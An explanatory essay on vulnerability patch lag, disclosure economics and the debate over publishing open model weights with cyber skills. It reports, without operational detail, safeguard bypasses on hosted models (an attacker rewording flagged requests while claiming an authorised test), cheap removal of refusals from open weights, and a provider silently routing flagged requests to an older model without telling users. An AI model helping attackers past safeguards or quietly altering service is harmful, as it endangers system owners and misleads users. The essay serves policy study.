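# What vulnerability patch-lag data implies for releasing open model weights

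## Software patches, attacks and downloadable models

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do things on a computer that its owner never permitted, such as reading private files or running their own programs. The software's maintainers correct it by writing a fix, also called a patch, which everyone who runs the software then has to install. Until they do, an attacker can target them with an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of the vulnerability.

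AI models can now do much of this work. The skill that lets a model find a vulnerability for a maintainer to fix also lets it write an exploit for an attacker. Some developers keep such models on their own servers, while others publish the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds, as files that anyone can download, run and modify. Governments, AI companies and security researchers disagree about when and on what conditions developers should publish the weights of models with these skills. Much of the disagreement arises because patches reach machines slowly and nobody can take back a published file.

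### The life of a vulnerability

Parcel is an invented program that lets an office receive large files through a web page. A small group of volunteers maintains it and keeps its source code public. Thousands of organisations run it, and some do not know they do because a manufacturer of hospital scanners has built it into its machines.

On March 2 a security researcher discovers that an outsider could use a mistake in Parcel to take over the server it runs on. The mistake is a zero-day, meaning that no fix exists, in this case because the maintainers don't know about it. It has been a zero-day since the faulty code was added, perhaps years ago, and the researcher cannot know whether someone else found it first. She writes to the maintainers privately, because a public warning would alert attackers before users had a fix to install. The maintainers confirm the problem, write a fix and check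 that it breaks nothing else.

On March 20 the maintainers add the fix to Parcel's public code. The next version is not ready, so ordinary users have nothing to install, but anyone can compare the old code with the new, find the mistake and work out what an attacker could do with it. The patch gap is the time when a fix is public but no update has shipped. For Parcel it lasts two weeks, until April 3, when the maintainers release version 4.2 with a notice describing the flaw. The vulnerability is now an N-day, meaning that it is publicly known and has a fix that some systems have not installed.

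Patch lag is the time from a fix becoming public to its installation on a given system. An office with automatic updates installs the fixed version, 4.2, on April 4, a lag of 15 days. A clinic waits for its IT contractor, who comes on June 10, so its lag is 82 days. The scanner manufacturer has to test the new version inside its own product and sends it to hospitals in November, which gives the scanners a lag of most of a year. One scanner, in a storeroom but still connected to a hospital network, never gets the update, so its lag has no end date.

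On April 9, a company notices the first known attack using the flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds the vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used. Parcel's time to exploit is 20 days counted from the public fix and 6 days counted from the notice, and published figures can differ for that reason alone. If attackers had been using the flaw in February, before either date, the figure would be negative. The office is already safe when the attacks begin, but the clinic is exposed to them for two months.

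Real software follows this course with variations. Firefox, the web browser made by Mozilla, has public source code, and so it has a patch gap. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, studied 18 of its security fixes from early 2026 and found a median of 19 days between the public fix and the release that carried it. Microsoft keeps the source code of Windows to itself and ships most fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, so a fix becomes visible and installable on the same day. That removes the patch gap but not the rest of the lag. It does not prevent comparison either, because attackers can compare the compiled programs, though the work is harder. At the slow end, Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, whose owners may have to wait for a fixed maintenance window or for firmware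 that only the vendor can supply. (They also use "patch gap" more broadly, for the whole time until a system has the fix, which is the patch lag in the terms used above.)

Maintainers have some control over the early stages. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, recommend that maintainers keep security fixes private until an update is ready to deploy, which would close the patch gap. While testing an AI model against Firefox at the research group Epoch AI, they found an unpublished vulnerability and reported it privately to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it in the October 27 release, and their article appeared three days later. Users who had not installed the release by then remained exposed.

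### Hosted models and open weights

A hosted model is one that people can use only through the servers of its developer or another provider. Users send requests and get answers, but never have a copy of the model. The developer can therefore monitor requests, close accounts, change the model for everyone overnight, or switch it off. The developer can also add safeguards, meaning training or filters intended to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. Many of the filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous.

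Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had to use most of these powers within three weeks in June 2026. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The US government learned of this and, on June 12, ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The programmer Simon Willison, whose script was calling Fable about once a minute, recorded the first failure at 9:59pm (Willison 2026). Anthropic had taken less than five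 hours to withdraw a product that, by its account, hundreds of millions of people could use.

The repair took longer, but it reached every user at once, without customers having to install anything. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, as the US commerce secretary confirmed (Fortune, 2026), and Fable 5 came back the next day.

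This is close to the best case for hosting, but it has limits. The 99% is Anthropic's own figure and covers one technique. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests in routine programming. Anthropic disputed that the original finding justified a recall, and wrote that it suspects no provider can currently build safeguards that nobody can bypass. Monitoring also reduces privacy, because the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to study how people get around the safeguards. Switching off a model does not let its developer retrieve an exploit the model has already written for someone.

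Some hosts also don't use the powers they have. Ament and colleagues had the model GLM-5.3 build attacks on Firefox, presenting the task as a security exercise. No company that served the model refused or blocked the requests, including its Chinese developer, Z.ai.

A developer that publishes open weights gives up these powers over every downloaded copy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, ran its own copy of an open-weight model for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers under its control, without sending any requests to Z.ai's service. An attacker could do the same, and Z.ai would have no requests to monitor and no account to close. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards,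 however well those safeguards resist cleverly worded requests.

Published models are also copied and modified. The Hugging Face page for Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) showed about 410,000 downloads (not unique users) in a month. It also listed 37 compressed versions of the model and three further-trained ones. According to Axios's *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai conceded when it announced GLM-5.3 that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the published model. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, has written of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from the growing cyber skills of open models.

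Until the day of release, a publisher can delay, test, or weaken a model. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. After release, the publisher can put out a better version, but nobody who holds the old one has to switch.

People may also be able to do more with published weights over time. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains come from additional training. By Z.ai's own measurements, that training raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for real vulnerabilities, from 24.4% to 54.4%. Few attackers could match Z.ai's resources, and few would need to retrain a model at all. Still, testing a model on its release day does not establish the limits of what models later trained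 from it can do.

Permanence also helps defenders. The June suspension cut off everyone using Fable 5, including people protecting their systems with it, while a security team running a downloaded model would not have been affected. Axios reported that when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in that summer, safeguards on the leading American models blocked its requests, and it used GLM-5.2, an open model, instead.

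### Two patching problems

The debate about open weights uses the word "patch" for two different repairs, and arguments often slide from one to the other.

One kind of repair is patching other people's software. Z.ai says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. Each can go through the same stages as the flaw in Parcel: somebody can write a fix, and the owners of affected machines can install it. The process is slow and never quite finishes, but the number of machines exposed to any given flaw falls over time. The date a developer publishes weights therefore determines how far the repairs have progressed when attackers get the model. Developers try to give defenders a head start, a period when attackers can't yet use the capability, through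 staged release, which gives access in steps, for example to selected defenders first and to everyone later. A head start helps only with the flaws that defenders find and fix while it lasts. New code brings new flaws, and attackers can still use the published model to look for them.

The other repair concerns the model's own safeguards. Suppose someone discovers wording that gets past them, or a cheap way to train the refusals out. The developer of a hosted model can respond as Anthropic did in June. The publisher of weights can correct the next version and its own hosted service, but every copy already downloaded keeps the weakness. Waiting does not help, since the number of people who know the method can only grow. The publisher therefore has to make the safeguards durable before release, meaning able to withstand deliberate modification by someone who has the weights.

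Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how easily fixing vulnerable software can be conflated with securing the model itself. The company offered the model through its own service in August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) called this measure temporary guardrails. During those two weeks, partners could look for vulnerabilities in important software and Z.ai could strengthen the model's controls. The value of the partners' work depends on how soon affected organisations install the resulting fixes, whereas stronger controls help only if people who download the weights can't remove them. If Z.ai had waited a year, far more machines would have been patched, but the controls would have been no harder to remove.

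An attacker can use a copy of a model without working safeguards to exploit zero-days and vulnerabilities whose patches have not been installed. The longer the patch lag, the more the attacker can do with that copy, which nobody can correct.

### Models that recur

Four models from 2026 appear throughout the evidence:

- April: Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic. Hosted, with access restricted to selected organisations.
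- June: GLM-5.2, from Z.ai. Open weights from June 16.
- August: GLM-5.3, from Z.ai. Hosted from August 14, with open weights from late August.
- October: Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot. Hosted from October 23, with open weights from November 4, the date Raschka (2026) gives in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

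## Three views on when weights may be published

Nearly everyone in the debate over open weights agrees that a model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. They disagree about what should happen before a developer publishes such a model. Some want the developer to wait until defenders have used the model, or one like it, to find and patch the worst flaws. Others would publish immediately, because they think capable attackers already have something similar and delay mostly hurts defenders who lack access. A third group cares less about timing and would publish only once the model's safeguards can survive deliberate attempts to remove them.

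Few participants hold one of these positions in pure form. Several argue for a premise without reaching a rule about weights.

### Wait until defenders have patched

The case for waiting to publish weights starts with the undiscovered flaws in software now in use. Nobody has found them because doing so took scarce human skill, but a capable model can work through them for whoever runs it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, tried this on his personal website and described the result in *The Defender's Window*, a post of August 17, 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, took about 15 minutes to list 13 problems and about an hour to fix them. Many probably posed no danger alone, though Brockman could imagine an attacker combining them with other flaws. One was an insecure version of jQuery, a widely used JavaScript library, which is a small example of patch lag.

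If most organisations have a backlog like this, it matters who gets to it first. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for this reason on April 7, the date Chmura (2026) gives in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. In announcing Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected defenders access, the company predicted that comparable capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not "committed to deploying them safely", and that the fallout "could be severe". (Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, quotes the passage in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) as an example of exaggerated language.)

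*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) gives Anthropic's reasoning in more detail. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Progress was so fast that other models would eventually learn to do the same, making serious attacks much easier. Anthropic let trusted defenders use the model first, which gave them time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had a comparable model, though not all of these were necessarily fixed.

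The same team thinks the head start is over. They found that GLM-5.3 is also good at building complete exploits on its own, and that Z.ai published it "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse", since simple techniques got past its safeguards in well over half of their simulated attacks. They add that defenders can benefit from it too. Defenders in Glasswing had a little under five months between the Mythos announcement and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights in late August.

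OpenAI followed a similar policy. Brockman writes that earlier in the year it began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies have since published open-weight models "only a few months behind the frontier". He expected the next such model, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name it, but he linked to GLM-5.3, as The Next Web reported in *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

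Brockman's ten recommendations are for organisations that have to defend themselves. They include giving the security team an AI agent, checking internet-facing systems first, working through the backlog of known vulnerabilities, and letting the agent draft and test patches while people review the important ones. He never asks Z.ai or anyone else to withhold weights. Deriving a rule about weights from his recommendations takes a strong further premise: publishing too early cannot be undone, whereas publishing too late delays access by some months and the developer can end the delay whenever it likes. When nobody knows how far the repairs have got, that difference favours waiting.

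It is much less clear how long to wait. Three weeks after the Mythos announcement, Chmura expected attackers to exploit known but unpatched flaws more over the following months. If that is the danger, the wait has to last until owners have installed fixes, not just until defenders have found flaws. Z.ai waited two weeks. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for delaying weights.

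Brockman gives no date or patch rate at which the window will have served its purpose, and his company's descriptions of it have shifted. On August 10, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare". On October 21, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it still described the window as open and said advanced offensive capabilities were not yet widely available. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's researchers had written that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. OpenAI also does not want the early group to stay small. In its earlier cybersecurity action plan, it rejected both unrestricted release and confining these capabilities to a few selected organisations.

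### Publish now and harden the software

Tom Uren, who writes the newsletter Seriously Risky Business, argued against relying on restriction in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). Lawfare published the article ten days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. His main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with partly automated attacks. OALABS Research obtained the man's working files from a compromised server he was using for the attacks. Although his prompts were often vague, the models looked up exposed services, suggested likely flaws, wrote exploit code and collected data.

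The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both hosted and with safeguards. The man told them he was running an authorised security test. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of the usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each by rewording the request. Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing what the user intends. He also thinks the man could now get the same automation from Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally. He therefore calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their own desk. Uren argues that withholding weights won't work, but he does not say that developers should publish more of them.

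The security researcher Thomas Ptacek went further in a remark that Willison (2026) reposted in July. He believes an open model from 2025 could break into most networks if someone built it a good harness, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working on a task. If he and Uren are right, publishing one more model adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond that from what people could already do.

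Their evidence is better for ordinary break-ins than for writing difficult exploits. The man in Addis Ababa used closed models, though Uren judges that an open one would have served him as well. Uren also concedes that attackers could not yet rely on an open model to run an entire campaign. In July, US and UK government testers found that the open model Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of 41 exploit tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

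People who favour publishing also point out that staged release leaves out some defenders. Hugging Face argues in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that open models give defenders the kind of capabilities attackers can get, which would otherwise be limited to a few well-resourced organisations. Three days after Brockman's post appeared, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue (2026), agreed with it but wanted to equip defenders with open models as well as hosted ones.

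Defenders who depend on a hosted model also depend on whoever controls it. The June restrictions on Fable 5 led many businesses and governments to look harder for AI "that no one else can terminate", according to the DeepLearning.AI letter *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes a smaller example from the same month. When safeguards flagged a request as a possible attempt to train another model on Fable's answers, they passed the request to an older model without telling the user. Anthropic apologised after protests and made the switch visible.

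The claims about attackers are in some tension with those about defenders. If last year's open model is good enough for attackers, a hospital can download it too, and gains less from a new one. The case for publishing is stronger if the two groups face different obstacles. Attackers can open fake accounts and lie about their purpose, while defenders mostly keep to a provider's terms. Defenders also have to find every way into a system, and an attacker needs only one.

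Lambert's version of the argument relies partly on the delay between closed and open models. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week Mythos was announced, he called it a "total blessing" that open models reproduce closed models' capabilities 6 to 18 months late. He argued that this lag lets people watch the frontier while a useful open ecosystem survives. He also thought the world could not rely for long on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure. In October, he summed up his view by saying that open models "are providing balance".

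Two of his April estimates have held up poorly. The lag for building exploits turned out to be about five months. He also guessed that a model the size of Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need around a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, which would put it beyond the reach of most attackers. He warned readers not to treat these figures as fact. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many.

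The most direct call to publish comes from the security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, own far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before release. Many break-ins depend on neglect, such as exposed administration pages, missing multi-factor authentication, or old software with known flaws, and AI could help fix these problems. Saxe wants American labs to offer their best cyber models widely on their own servers, with monitoring, and also to publish stronger open weights. He accepts that the weights would give attackers "more capability in the shadows". But he expects that if American labs abandon the open market, Western companies will end up letting Chinese models run commands on their servers, which he thinks is more dangerous.

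People on this side treat hardening as the lasting answer mainly because an installed fix keeps working whichever models attackers acquire later. Hardening need not be left to the market alone. CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), an opinion piece, says AI companies should find flaws and write patches, but government should be responsible for the long-term defence strategy.

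### What attackers gain from privacy

About a week before he recommended publishing more weights, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the US government was worrying about the wrong model. Mythos was more capable, but it ran on servers that teams monitor for misuse around the clock. Attackers who used a hosted model had to keep creating fake accounts and disguising their requests. Even when that worked, the provider's logs recorded their methods, aims and targets. Saxe thinks this risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents over the previous nine months.

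GLM-5.2 removed the risk because, by Saxe's estimate, anyone could retrain it to accept every request and then run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips, "in a warehouse somewhere". He expected the retraining to be trivial. He predicted a black market in access to such models, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords.

He therefore considers peak capability a poor guide to danger, because a slightly weaker model that nobody watches may help an attacker more than the best model under supervision. This weakens the common claim that hosted models can substitute for private ones, because even a more capable hosted model is not a full replacement.

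The man in Addis Ababa is a difficult case for Saxe's argument, because he attacked even though more than a thousand of his sessions left evidence with two companies. But he was careless enough to leave his full name and LinkedIn profile on a compromised server. An intelligence service or an established ransomware gang would presumably care more about the session logs.

Saxe considers private attack agents inevitable and wants defenders to have the best hosted models first, even if some attackers reach those too. He does not conclude that developers should hold weights back, but someone who doubted that such agents are inevitable could draw that conclusion from his other premises. If published weights help attackers by giving them privacy, then those weights lack a safeguard that still works when the model is run privately.

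### Publish only with safeguards that survive modification

Most of a hosted model's protections run on the server, outside the model itself. Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*. It also planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions at first to selected partners and verified users, KrASIA reported in *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. People who download the weights get the training but not the screening, monitoring or identity checks.

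Users can also undo a model's safety training. Researchers have found that retraining a safe open model to accept harmful requests takes surprisingly little effort, according to the news site Newsroom America in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Saxe and Uren agree, though both think restriction is futile. Uren lists ineffective, easily removed guardrails among the reasons open models appeal to attackers. Not every attacker has to do the retraining. Lambert and Florian Brand's podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026) links to two companies that sell access to "abliterated" models, which have had their refusals removed.

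On this view, a model with dangerous skills should stay on servers until its developer has built in and tested protection that lasts, because neither a newer version nor a longer wait fixes the copies people download.

Anthropic's complaint about GLM-5.3 supports this position at least as well as it supports waiting, because Fasano and colleagues object to the weak safeguards as well as the timing. But they compare GLM-5.3 with Claude models on Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker has no copy of the weights to alter. An open model may be unable to meet that standard.

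Anyone who made durability a condition would have to define it. In a meaningful test, evaluators would copy attackers by spending a stated sum to remove the refusals from the weights, then measure how well the resulting model writes exploits. Testing only whether the refusals resist clever wording would not be enough. The sum and the passing score would both be hard to set, since a lone criminal and a government can spend very different amounts.

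The test would also have to come before the weights are published. CAISI described GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed", but it published that assessment on July 8, about three weeks after the weights came out. Its assessment of GLM-5.3, published on September 17, also came about three weeks after that model's weights.

A model could also pass because it never learned the skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. Removing a model's refusals doesn't expose a skill it never learned, but later training can add skills, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Testers would therefore have to try such training, which Saxe calls "gain-of-function fine-tuning", as well as removing refusals.

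Lambert firmly supports open models, but in April he allowed that cyber abuse might be a red line above which releasing open weights becomes "morally grey". In one of three questions for further study published in Interconnects, he asked how governments could monitor, and if necessary regulate, narrow cyber skills without a general ban. He thought such a ban would only hand the technology to another country.

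Uren's point about intent is a problem for safeguards that work. People make much the same requests whether they want to fix a flaw or exploit it, so a hosted provider has to check who is asking. OpenAI, for instance, makes security teams apply before they can use its model GPT-Daybreak-Blue for defensive work. Nobody checks who is using a downloaded copy, so a lasting refusal would stop a hospital's security team as well as attackers. Open weights would then lose much of their value for defence, though they would remain useful for research and ordinary business. If no known method passes the test, the condition also amounts to a ban on publishing the most capable models until somebody invents one that does.

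### Who profits

All of these rules would benefit some company. Anthropic and OpenAI sell hosted access, which open models typically undercut on price. OpenAI also supplies its restricted cyber models through security vendors, as it explains in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). The critic Gary Marcus notes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after it called Mythos too dangerous to release, and that it was selling a version with guardrails two months later. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang wants more open American models, sells the chips that run them, and Hugging Face built its business on sharing models. Z.ai's shares rose more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June, according to KrASIA, while GLM-5.2 was attracting attention. Safety delays can also benefit developers, who increasingly keep a few weeks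 of exclusive access before they release weights, as Brand observes on the podcast with Lambert. A durability test would favour developers that could afford it, and closed developers would never have to take it. In his lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert counts investors protecting their portfolio companies among the backers of openness, and says that building open models set his own career apart. Yoav Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the discussion. These interests are a reason to check everyone's claims, but they don't make the claims false.

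### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about what happens in practice.

- How quickly do defenders adopt new tools and install fixes? Saxe thinks the speed of adoption matters most, and that defenders will hurry because they are already losing. If most machines get a fix within weeks, a short delay before publishing weights achieves a lot. If many machines never get it, no realistic delay is long enough.
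- How quickly do attackers act? A fix that takes two months to install does little good if attackers have an exploit in two days. But an exploit is only one step in an attack. Lambert points out that a hacker with a working Firefox exploit still needs people to visit a malicious website.
- What do defenders do with early access? In April Lambert wondered how much of the most important software people could clean up in a few months, and what would never get fixed. A commentator in Lawfare doubted that keeping Mythos or GPT-5.5 within a government-approved circle for 90 days would achieve much, and wanted the government to find out whether vendors were "actually patching the bugs".
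- What would attackers use instead? The answer may differ between an amateur who needs help with everything and an expert who wants to save time. If Saxe is right about logs, a good substitute also has to be private.
- How durable can safeguards be? If cheap retraining defeats every known kind, a durability condition rules out publication. If some kinds hold against everyone but the richest attackers, developers could publish capable models without relying on patches arriving in time.
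- Can a rule bind every developer? One company that publishes early ends the head start for everyone. Saxe thinks that stopping the spread would take a degree of cooperation between the US and China that has failed on Taiwan, Iran and climate change. Z.ai's voluntary delay is some evidence that Chinese developers will hold weights back, for two weeks at least.

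## How far publishing weights resembles disclosing a vulnerability

The idea of giving defenders a head start predates AI models that can find flaws. The researcher who reported the Parcel flaw privately was following a common compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps quiet for an agreed period (an embargo) while the maintainers prepare a fix. People who want developers to hold back weights until defenders have patched are proposing much the same arrangement for models. But only some of the reasons this compromise works for vulnerabilities apply to weights.

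### Why the best deadline is neither zero nor infinite

Arora, Telang and Xu's *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008) models the embargo as two decisions. A coordinator who learns of a flaw decides how long to keep it secret, and the software's vendor decides when to release a patch. The coordinator wants to keep society's total cost low, including both the cost of making the patch and the losses from attacks. The vendor pays to make the patch but bears only part of its customers' losses, so it tends to patch later than would be best for society.

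Suppose a vendor could finish a patch in 40 days by reassigning engineers from other projects, or in 200 days at its usual pace. If the coordinator publishes at once, attackers know about the flaw for at least 40 days before customers have a patch. If the coordinator never publishes, the vendor takes 200 days, and an attacker might find the flaw independently at any point in that time. A deadline of about 40 days avoids both problems, as long as the vendor would rather reassign engineers than face the publicity. In general, the coordinator should keep the flaw secret until one more day of secrecy would allow more harm, from attackers who find the flaw themselves, than it would prevent by giving the vendor time.

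*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, used records from CERT, a coordinating body, and the website SecurityFocus, and found that disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner. Vendors now usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before it is disclosed. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, popularized that limit and has enforced it against large companies. In January 2015 it published flaws in Microsoft's software two days before Microsoft had planned to fix them, and it did the same to Apple within two weeks, as eWeek reported. Its current policy allows another 30 days when a patch exists but few people have installed it, a small allowance for patch lag.

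*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions under which this kind of disclosure protects people. Attackers must not already know about the flaw. The vendor must be able to patch it before someone else finds it. And users must be able to install the published patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit.

### Does disclosure make anyone safer?

All of this assumes that finding and fixing flaws is worth the trouble. Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), questioned even that. Suppose a researcher is the only person who knows about a flaw. If she discloses it, attackers learn of it too, and they cause some loss P on machines whose owners are slow to patch. If she says nothing and nobody else finds the flaw, there is no loss. If an attacker does find it, he causes a further loss S in secret before anyone notices, and then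 the public attacks follow as well. With r as the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, disclosure lowers the expected loss only if

r × (S + P) > P

If S and P are equal, disclosing is right only when r exceeds one half. Rescorla thought secret attacks were probably much rarer than public ones, because fewer people can carry them out, and that would raise the threshold. Patch lag enters the formula through P. If every owner installed the fix on the day of disclosure, P would be close to zero and disclosing would nearly always be right. Rescorla's objection becomes stronger the longer machines stay unpatched.

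Finding flaws could still be worthwhile if software eventually ran short of them. Rescorla looked for signs of this in ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. Using regressions, he found no significant decline in the rate of discovery for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, he found a clear decline only for 1999. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. With only 39 recorded flaws in FreeBSD and 51 in Red Hat, he could easily have missed a gradual decline. Andy Ozment's Cambridge dissertation presents evidence that discoveries were declining in another operating system, OpenBSD.

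The value of giving defenders a head start with an AI model depends heavily on whether software runs short of flaws. The 10,000 or more vulnerabilities that Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview could be most of the flaws attackers would have used, or a tiny fraction of them. Rescorla's data come from a time when people searched for flaws by hand, so they can't show how fast a model would run out of flaws to find.

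In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured how attackers respond when a flaw becomes public. They used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so that they could treat attempts to break in as attacks. They tracked 328 vulnerabilities over nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Comparing each vulnerability with itself over time, they estimated that publishing a secret flaw added about 0.11 attacks per machine per day, and that releasing a patch added another 0.17. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch was available and 40 days when it was not, apparently because attackers were learning from the patches.

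The estimated effect of patches depended on the method of analysis. When Arora and colleagues also allowed for the time since each patch came out, they found that a patch for an already public flaw sharply reduced attacks, while a patch that revealed a secret flaw caused a spike followed by a slow decline. The exact figures deserve little weight, because attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities and decoys cannot record attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

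*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that the finder announced to everyone at once with flaws that the finder first reported privately. Immediate disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, but the total number of attacks stayed about the same because they also ended sooner. An earlier paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), had found a slight drop in the total. In an article for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham attribute the earlier end to disclosure speeding up countermeasures and to attackers moving to other flaws when an attack stops working.

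Immediate disclosure did more harm when many vulnerabilities came out together. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may target these busy periods because security staff are overloaded. This finding is a warning for model releases, since a capable model can produce vulnerability reports on many programs at once.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Much of the argument about secrecy depends on Rescorla's r, the chance that someone else finds the flaw. In a mailing-list exchange about his paper, he called independent rediscovery an open question that had not received enough study. Two teams published widely different estimates in 2017.

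Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits and checked how many of the underlying flaws had since become public. CyberScoop reported that 0.87% had become public after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead measured how often different people reported the same flaw to the same software project. Of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all serious, 12.7% had more than one independent finder. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only 2 of 57 for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In Chrome and Android, over 60% of the repeat reports arrived within a month of the first. The team lowered the browser figures from an earlier version of the study after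 realising that Google's automatic testing system had generated some of the duplicates and that some people had reported the same bug twice.

Much of the difference comes from the data each team had. Many bug hunters search the same popular browsers and phones, often with the same tools. The flaws in RAND's collection came from people who wanted to keep them secret, and may have been harder to find. Herr and colleagues could count rediscoveries only until a patch came out, because hardly anyone reports a flaw after that. Neither team measured how often a hostile government finds a flaw and keeps it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of secrecy worry most about such cases.

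Neither estimate is exactly Rescorla's r, so this comparison is rough. With a 12.7% chance of rediscovery, disclosure would be worthwhile only if secret attacks did about seven times as much damage as public ones. That threshold would fall to one and a half times with a 40% chance.

### Embargoes in 2026

By spring 2026, some maintainers suspected that AI had made rediscovery much more likely. On April 28, Jeremy Stanley posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* to oss-security, a mailing list for people who handle flaws in open-source software. The projects Stanley worked on were receiving a flood of reports from researchers using language models. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that a language model had found, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo.

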